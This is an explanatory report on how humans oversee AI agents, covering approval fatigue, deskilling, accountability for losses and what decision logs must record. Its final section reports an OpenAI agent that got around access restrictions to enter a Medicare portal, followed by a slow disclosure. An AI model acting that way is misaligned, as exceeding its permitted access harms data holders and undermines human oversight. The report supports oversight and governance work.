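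The two answers are compatible, because a developer can write much less code and still find checking an agent's code tiring. Respondents most often gave the top two ratings to understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Software that enforces permissions helps little with any of these. It can stop an agent from deleting a database, but someone still has to check that the permitted changes work as intended.

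The survey didn't compare developers who have automatic enforcement with those who don't, so it can't show how much work enforcement saves. Respondents may also overestimate how much time agents save them. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with them. That study tested tools from early 2025, and agents have improved since.

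Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't necessarily give the same attention to their agents' actions. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The careful code reviewers did look more closely than the others at four of the seven types of action in the survey, including destructive commands. Approving an action requires predicting what a command will do, whereas code reviewers have a list of changed lines to read.

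Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Better-informed developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each prompt, but the survey can't test this explanation. For most types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

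Only 20% of respondents logged or audited agent actions. The rest may struggle to find out later what they approved.

These figures are self-reported. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can also be sensible. The sample isn't representative of developers in general, because Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and nearly two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States. They also discarded 251 responses that arrived suspiciously fast, which may have removed some honest ones.

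### Mental strain

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about what they call "brain fry", mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI had experienced it, and that people who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk. The News International's *‘AI brain fry’* reports that workers who oversaw AI a lot had 12% more mental fatigue, by their own account, than those who did less of it.

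The 14% isn't very alarming by itself, because it includes respondents who had ever felt this way while using any kind of AI. CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* reports a comparison more relevant to permission rules, in which strain rose sharply when people supervised several AI systems at once, but stress fell when AI took over repetitive tasks. Answering routine approval prompts is repetitive, so automating it should reduce stress, provided people don't then take on more agents than they can follow.

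Wu and colleagues found a related pattern. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that agents had reduced their job satisfaction. Neither survey can show causation, since people who are unhappy at work may find every part of it more demanding.

### From the keyboard to other teams

When developers approve every command, each does a little security work. Automatic enforcement moves much of this work to people who may never see the task. Administrators install the enforcement point and maintain its settings. Security staff write company-wide rules and investigate alerts. The agent owner decides what the agent is for and checks that it still needs its access. The user describes the task, answers the remaining prompts and checks the result.

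Garner Health now uses auto mode every day. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, told Vorwerck that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. But the company has had to build standard workflows for its engineers and collect data on how people use them. Magnussen thinks it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without that data. At Gusto, agents connect to other tools through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts what the tools can do, and someone has to maintain that proxy. Neither company reports how many hours this work takes.

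The survey by Wu and colleagues gives a good reason to take some of these decisions away from individuals. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while the type of work, such as documentation or security, explained only 2.1%. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on which actions agents may take freely, and managers to count supervision as work and leave time for it.

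### What grows with the number of agents

A company does some of the new work once and repeats the rest for every agent or every action.

| Work | Who usually does it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Install the enforcement point and the decision log | Administrators | Very little, apart from upgrades |
| Write and test rules | Security staff, with someone who knows the job | New kinds of task and changes in the business |
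| Review an agent's purpose and access | Agent owner | The number of agents |
| Decide escalated cases and investigate alerts | Users and security staff | The number of actions |
| Work out what agents can reach through one another | Security staff | The number of connections between agents |

Suppose a company expands from five agents that all do one job to 100 agents that do four jobs. If it takes 40 hours to write and test the rules for each job, the company spends 160 hours on rules instead of 40, but most of that work is done only once. If an owner spends an hour a quarter reviewing each agent, the reviews rise from five hours a quarter to 100. If each agent escalates two cases a day and each case takes five minutes, the daily work rises from 50 minutes to almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time employees can do.

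Connections between agents can grow faster than the number of agents. Five agents form ten possible pairs and 100 form 4,950, although a company can rule out most of these by not letting agents call one another. A company that plans staffing from a trial with five agents can therefore badly underestimate the staff it will need for 100.

People can replace some repeated work with work they do once. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and asked them to draw their process. Park and colleagues identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand and updating assets. Updating assets means turning guidance that a developer keeps repeating into something reusable. For example, a developer who has told an agent three times to leave the billing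 folder alone could write a deny rule for it. The coding sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so they can't show how much work this saves over a year.

### The skills each task needs

Rule writers have to turn intentions into conditions that software can check. Suppose a marketing manager says an agent "shouldn't pester customers". The rule writer might propose a limit of one promotional email per customer in any seven days. She then has to decide whether delivery notices and emails from other agents count, and what to do about a customer with two email addresses, and each decision adds a case to test.

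Whoever sets an agent's access has to know what the company's systems connect to. An agent that can only edit a spreadsheet of product prices can still change what customers pay if the online shop loads that spreadsheet every night. The spreadsheet's permission settings won't show this connection, so someone has to know about it or trace it.

Reading a decision log is partly a matter of noticing how entries relate to each other. Here are three entries from one night:

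```
02:14  read  payroll/june.csv       deny   rule 12
02:15  run   monthly_report script  allow  rule 4
02:16  read  tmp/summary.csv        allow  rule 2
```

A beginner might see a successful refusal followed by two harmless actions, but an experienced reader would ask whether the report script has its own access to payroll. If it does, the summary file may contain the figures that rule 12 was supposed to keep from the agent.

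Investigating an incident takes method as well as technical knowledge. Suppose a customer complains on Friday that their parcel went to the wrong address, and the log shows that an agent changed it. The investigator should save the agent's records before anyone restarts it, then look for the earliest wrong change, which may have happened on Tuesday. The investigator also has to separate the agent's changes from those customers made themselves, and find out which parcels are still in the warehouse.

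To overrule the machine well, a person usually needs a fact the machine doesn't have. An automated reviewer might block an agent from restarting a payment server because a restart interrupts service, but an engineer who knows the server has already frozen can safely allow it. The reviewer might also let an agent copy backups to cheaper storage abroad, which the engineer should stop if the company has promised a customer that the data will stay in Germany. People hear about refusals more often than routine approvals, so they get more practice at letting actions through than at stopping them.

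### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people may lose such skills just when they need them most. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to and left the rest to the operator, who also had to watch the automatic system and take over if something went wrong.

Monitoring an automated plant doesn't maintain the skills an operator needs to take control of it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people develop it by making decisions and seeing the results. Yet the operator usually takes over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

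An engineer who has to judge an escalated command needs to know what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A developer who follows an agent's work all day has a similar feel for it. If automated review handles everything until 3 a.m. and then escalates one command, the engineer on call has to judge that command without having followed the work.

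Watching more closely isn't a good solution. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

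The argument also applies to software agents, but its importance depends on how easily an agent can be stopped. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and many agents are easier to stop than an aircraft in flight. A company can pause its payment agent overnight and have the finance manager look at the problem in the morning. Lost skills matter more for an agent that defends a network during an attack, since stopping it could make things worse.

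Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People who click through permission prompts learn little about judging commands, so automated review may make them less familiar with the agent's normal work without much reducing their skill at spotting harm.

Bainbridge's concern about later generations seems harder to answer. She feared that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned from manual work, which the next generation wouldn't have. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises the same problem for AI agents, warning that if they take over junior jobs, people may lose the route to becoming experts. Many of today's supervisors learned to write code or check invoices before agents could do it.

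### Evidence that skills fade

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to help spot growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months after.

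This may not have been a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections, including that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

A newer Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before using the AI and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from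 those at the start.

The trial is too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp. The AI also hadn't improved their detection while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Two other studies looked at people who were learning. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which *Brainrot* (2026) describes, 52 novice software engineers worked with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was no longer available. Their later performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often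 they had asked for help.

These four studies are reasonable evidence that people learn less when AI does the thinking, but weak evidence that experts forget what they already know. All four measured how well people did a task themselves. None tested whether people get worse at judging an agent's actions after months of automated review, which is the loss that matters most here.

Such a loss could also go unnoticed. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers skill loss relatively visible because people fail assessments they used to pass. A hospital can also count the growths its doctors find, but a company that never tests its approvers has no similar measure of their skill.

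This may matter less for a doctor who will nearly always have the AI, because a person and an AI together often do better than the person did alone. That reason is less convincing for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, since she has to be able to see what it missed.

### Practice, drills and rotation

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want people who oversee agents to do the underlying task regularly without AI. *AI as Teammate* also describes restoring lost practice as the most straightforward remedy in principle. All three base their case for practice on earlier research, and none tests it on people who supervise agents.

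In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A company could give developers similar practice with approvals by having each of them review an agent's requests by hand for one morning a week. They would stay familiar with normal requests, but could go for months without seeing a harmful one.

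Drills can let staff practise rare cases. A company could show staff the records of an old incident up to the first alert, ask what they would do, then show them what happened. This gives them the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary for learning. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so a drill should teach a general approach, such as stopping a payment before investigating it. Staff who have only memorised a past incident may not recognise a different kind.

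Rotation moves people between supervising agents and doing the work themselves. It requires enough people who can do both jobs, and a company that adopted agents because it was short of staff will have difficulty finding them. Breaks and shared shifts give people time to recover. The attention experiments that Bainbridge cites support limiting how long anyone watches a quiet display, but they don't show how long someone can review a steady stream of alerts.

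Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and giving people who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Security teams could use the test alerts that measure how well they review in the same way. But employers could use the results in performance reviews, and Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a system's failures would make operators stop trusting it. It therefore seems better to tell staff that test alerts exist, plant only a few, and keep individual scores out of pay decisions.

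*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found in an experiment that people handed over less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback meant to make them more aware of how they were using it. An approval tool could try something similar by asking a person to predict what a command will change before showing them the reviewer's verdict. This would slow each decision, so it would suit rare, consequential requests better than routine ones.

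A company with enough reviewers could test these remedies. It could randomly assign half the reviewers to a monthly drill, leave the others' training unchanged, and after six months compare how many planted harmful requests each group caught. If the groups did equally well, the company could use the drill time for something else.

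## Who is accountable when an enforced rule permits harm

Even well-trained reviewers can't refuse a payment if the rules don't require their review. If that payment turns out to be fraudulent, the software has still worked as designed and the log contains only allowed actions, but someone has to bear the loss.

### A loss that every rule allowed

Suppose the new supplier that received nine payments in a week was a fraud. On Monday, an accounts clerk approved adding it to the supplier list. By Friday, the payment agent had paid it nine invoices of $4,900 each, or $44,100 in total. The agent's instructions were to match each invoice to a purchase order, but no rule enforced this, and the agent accepted order numbers that the fraudster had made up. Each payment was within the $5,000 limit, so all nine went through.

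To divide responsibility fairly, the company can ask what each candidate knew, what they could control and what they had agreed to answer for. Suppose it finds this:

| Candidate | What they knew | What they could control | What they had agreed to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the rules | New suppliers are riskier than old ones | The wording of the rules | Rules that match the finance director's decisions |
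| Clerk who approved the supplier | A company name and an account number | A yes or no for each supplier | Checking new suppliers, among other work |
| Agent owner, who manages supplier payments | No rule enforced the purchase-order match | The agent's instructions, and whether to pause it | The agent's purpose, access and results |
| Security team | Which rules were running | Enforcement, alerts and stopping the agent | Applying the rules and reading alerts by the next morning |
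| Vendor of the agent | The agent sometimes accepts false order numbers, as its manual warns | The model and the default settings | What the contract lists |
| Finance director | The analyst had proposed a weekly cap for each supplier | Whether to use the agent, and within what limits | The decision to use it |
| The company | Whatever its staff knew between them | Staffing, budgets and the choice of vendor | Its debts to its bank and its real suppliers |

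The analyst is less to blame than he may first appear. He proposed a cap of $10,000 a week for each supplier, which would have held the loss to $9,800, but the finance director turned it down because it would have delayed payments to honest new suppliers. The analyst would deserve much more of the blame if he had forgotten to write a cap that the director had asked for.

The security team enforced exactly what other people had decided, and it had no way to tell a real packaging company from a fake one. Its responsibility depends on whether it left an alert unread. If the anomaly rule raised an alert after the fifth payment and nobody read it until the following week, the team shares responsibility for the last four payments, totaling $19,600.

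The vendor supplied the agent that made the mistake with the order numbers. But the manual warned about such mistakes, so the company could have written a rule to check the numbers against its own records. A vendor that knew about the problem and kept quiet would be much more accountable.

The agent owner agreed to answer for the agent's results, so he has to explain the loss, try to recover the money and get the rules changed, whether or not he did anything wrong. He also deserves some blame, because he knew that no rule enforced the purchase-order match and could have asked for one.

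Being "accountable" can mean paying for a loss, explaining and repairing it, or deserving blame for it, and a different person may be accountable in each sense. Here the company pays and the agent owner explains. The finance director made the most important decision, because she knew the cap was missing and could have added it, but even she may not deserve much blame. If a cap would have cost the company $20,000 a year in late payments, and the company expected a fraud of this size once every five years, rejecting the cap was a sensible decision that turned out badly.

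### The company, the business leader or the vendor

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio thinks an organisation is responsible for whatever its agents do once it switches them on. He told Help Net Security that regulators and courts have been consistent about this, though he doesn't name any rulings, and that "the vendor is never the answer". The rule is still sensible for dealing with outsiders, because a supplier who is owed $4,000 can't see how the company divided the work between its staff, software and vendor, and shouldn't have to find out before asking for the money.

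"Never" is too strong, though. In a piece contributed to The Hacker News, a security vendor says that a vendor that builds an agent into its own product, such as a customer database, owns that agent. The two positions can be reconciled. If the agent in the database emails the wrong customers, the company that uses it must answer to those customers, and can then try to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract.

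Inside the company, Nandakumara wants the business leader who approved the agent's use to be accountable for the outcome. He wants the head of information security to be responsible for the guardrails, including what the agent can access, what it is allowed to do and how quickly someone can stop it. He thinks it is a mistake to make security responsible for business decisions by default, which he says happens when nobody else is named.

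Nandakumara's division is mostly right, but it makes security responsible for the $5,000 limit, because the limit is part of what the agent may do. Choosing between $5,000 and $2,000 is a business decision, since it depends on how much fraud the company will tolerate to pay its suppliers on time. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a finer division, in which a risk owner is responsible for authorisation, the team that runs the platform for enforcement, and security operations for the logs. The finance director would then be accountable for the amount, and the platform team for ensuring that the software applies it.

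Shared agents make responsibility harder to divide. According to the piece in The Hacker News, personal agents work within one employee's permissions, while agents shared by several teams often have broader access than any of their users and no clear owner. A warehouse assistant with no authority to pay suppliers could ask a shared agent to pay an invoice, and the agent's own credentials would allow the payment. South wants agents to prove what their user has delegated to them and to remain distinguishable from that user, so that investigators can tell who acted. He also says that no popular protocol supports agents that work for a group whose members have different permissions.

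The best argument for holding vendors more accountable is that they can know and change things their customers can't. A vendor can see how often its agent accepts false order numbers across thousands of companies, and it can change the default for all of them at once. After an agent deleted PocketOS's data, Railway began delaying such deletions for every customer, which no customer could have done alone.

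But a vendor that had to pay for every loss would also pay for the bad rules of its customers, who would then have less reason to write good ones. It seems fairer to hold vendors responsible for errors they concealed, controls that didn't work and defaults that were plainly unsafe. Customers would be responsible for what they asked the agent to do and the limits they chose. Contracts can set out this division in advance, although a small shop can rarely change a large vendor's terms.

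### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often look first at whoever was nearest, although all these positions assume they will look at who had control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator who had little control in a complex automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

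One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running.

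Elish says that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that the public and the press focused on those actions and gave much less attention to the people who had designed the control room or cut corners on maintenance. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Suppose the clerk who approved the false supplier had to answer 300 prompts in six hours that Monday, which is 72 seconds each. Calling a supplier on a number she has looked up herself takes ten minutes. The prompt showed a name and an account number, but not that the company had never ordered anything from this supplier. Like the operators, she had to decide from a display that left out the most important fact, and other people had designed the display and set her workload.

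Most people in her place would probably have pressed the same button, since even Anthropic's paid testers approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands they saw. Disciplining her would make the company appear to have dealt with the problem, but the next clerk would still face another 300 prompts.

Suppose instead that only three of the 300 prompts concerned new suppliers, the software marked them clearly, and the clerk had agreed to call each supplier, which would have taken half an hour in total. If she skipped the calls and recorded that she had made them, she had real control and failed to use it, so calling her a crumple zone would understate her responsibility.

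A company can find out whether the clerk or the working arrangement is mainly at fault by planting a few false suppliers among the real requests. If most of the clerk's colleagues approve them too, the arrangement is mainly at fault, and whoever set the workload should answer for it. If nearly all of them refuse, the company has better grounds for asking why she didn't.

Replacing approvers with written rules doesn't remove the problem, because the person nearest to the loss is then the one who wrote the rule. The log would link all nine payments to a rule with the analyst's name on it. Unless someone had recorded the director's decision about the cap, the analyst would look solely responsible.

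### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has two articles on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for screening job applicants and for judging whether people are creditworthy. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

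- understand what the system can and can't do;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

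These duties would make it hard for a company to shift blame onto an overworked approver. A company that gave one person 300 decisions a day about job applicants, and no time to read the applications, could hardly claim to have supported her. However, companies don't have to comply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

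An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, so neither article would apply to the company in the example, even after 2027. The articles also don't determine who bears a loss. That would depend mostly on the company's contracts and on national law about negligence and fraud.

In finance, binding rules can hold named people accountable for failures at their firms. Nandakumara says that the UK's senior managers regime and APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. The UK rules rest on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, a regulator can take action against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business if the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which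 APRA administers with the securities regulator ASIC, also requires accountable executives to take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures.

These rules make people responsible for areas of the business rather than for particular agents, so a bank's head of payments would answer for a payment agent even if nobody had named an owner for it. The manager isn't automatically at fault when money is lost, because the regulator has to look at what the manager did beforehand. In the example, a regulator would want to know whether the finance director had weighed the cap's drawbacks or simply ignored the analyst. However, these rules don't apply to her if her company sells kitchen equipment.

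### What official guidance advises

Most of the advice on agents that governments published in 2026 recommends that organisations decide beforehand who is responsible. Singapore published its framework on 22 January. In *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide, so a company that ignores it does not in itself break the law.

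According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a ministry announcement, one of the framework's four parts is to make people "meaningfully accountable" through approval checkpoints. A checkpoint alone can't do this, since the clerk with 300 prompts was at a checkpoint. The framework addresses part of this problem. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, it also recommends regular audits and advises companies to allow for automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Under the framework, companies should divide responsibility among decision makers, product teams and security teams, and their contracts with outside parties should cover security, performance and data protection.

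The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners issued on 1 May is also advice. It treats accountability as a separate category of risk, alongside excessive privileges, poor configuration, unexpected behaviour and the way agents connect to other systems. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its call for "explicit accountability". In separate advice for large organisations, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Directorate tells them to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks from their own use of AI and from attackers who use it.

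The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* goes further than advice, but only for Australian government bodies, whose technical standard it extends. It describes a system that runs by itself while people observe and intervene when necessary, and it calls for logs of the system's reasoning that can support human review and accountability.

Official guidance may still matter in a dispute. Where the legal test is whether a manager took reasonable steps, a regulator may well compare her actions with what the guidance recommended at the time. A finance firm that never named anyone to answer for its agents would have some difficulty justifying that.

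### What the decision log must hold

Without good records, people will blame whoever is named in the records they have. Assigning blame starts with the same records that staff need to explain an alert, such as the agent's owner, its permissions at the time and what it had read. Infosecurity Magazine also lists who approved the agent's use, which version of the policy applied, any human approval the action required, and where and when the agent retrieved each input. These records should be linked so that a reader can follow the task through each tool call and any messages to other agents to the final action.

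These records would let an investigator reconstruct the nine payments, but they wouldn't be enough to judge the people fairly. The company would also need to know what the clerk saw and who decided against the cap. For the last payment, the linked records might look like this:

```
PAYMENT, Friday 10:42
action       pay $4,900 to supplier 2291
agent        payments-1, owned by the supplier payments manager
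task         "pay this week's invoices"
decision     allow, rule 1, policy version 14
facts used   supplier is on the list, amount is under $5,000
inputs       invoice from an outside email, received 10:15

SUPPLIER 2291, Monday 15:20
approved by  accounts clerk
shown        company name, account number
workload     prompt 212 of 300 that day, answered in 9 seconds

POLICY VERSION 14
written by   finance systems analyst
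approved by  finance director
considered   weekly cap per supplier, rejected to avoid late payments
```

The payment record shows that the rule worked as written. An investigator would learn from the supplier record that nine seconds was a short time, but also that the clerk had little to read and many more prompts to answer. Only the policy record would lead the investigator to the finance director. Few systems would create that record automatically, because the decision was made in a meeting, so someone has to write the decision down when the company approves the policy.

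Recording that an agent read a document is easy, but establishing that the document changed what the agent did is much harder. The magazine calls for records that show whether an input influenced a decision, but probably no one can guarantee that. An investigator can test for influence by running the task again without the document, although an agent may act differently on each run even with the same inputs.

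The reasoning logs in the Australian standard can suggest where to look, but planted text can distort them, so they can't replace records made outside the model.

People shouldn't be able to change a log that may be used to judge their conduct. If the security team runs both the enforcement software and the log, another department could keep a copy. The company also has to decide how long to keep the records. Six months, the minimum in the AI Act, would be too short if the company discovered the false supplier in its annual audit.

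Many organisations couldn't produce such records today. In the survey behind Nandakumara's remarks, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### The Medicare portal timeline

A complete log helps only if the people who need it know that something has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent got around access restrictions, so its action wasn't permitted. OpenAI had both developed and run the agent, so nobody could dispute whether the vendor or the deployer was responsible. The case shows how long it can take before anyone outside the company can ask for an explanation.

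Most of them come from government emails and text messages released on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* put in order:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. |
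| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach. |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry. |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. |

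OpenAI had known about the breach for at least four of the 12 weeks before it sent the email. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to inform people even when the information is partial. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

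The government then took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. Services Australia had rated the impact as low, and OpenAI had reported no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. The agency also searched its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. This was a sensible precaution because the only other account came from the company responsible.

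OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. They acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

The November recommendations could change this, although their wording is cautious. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they include mandatory reporting by AI companies, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the text says the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. It also suggests exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in Parliament in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose penalties.

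Nobody has yet established publicly whether OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not broken any law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not released the full review.

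Under one recommendation, officials would explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would give some support to people who want vendors to bear more responsibility. The offence as described depends on who developed the model, so it might apply to a vendor even if a customer was running the agent. The recommendation doesn't specify whether paying a fraudster's invoices would count as harmful conduct by the model if every rule allowed the payments.
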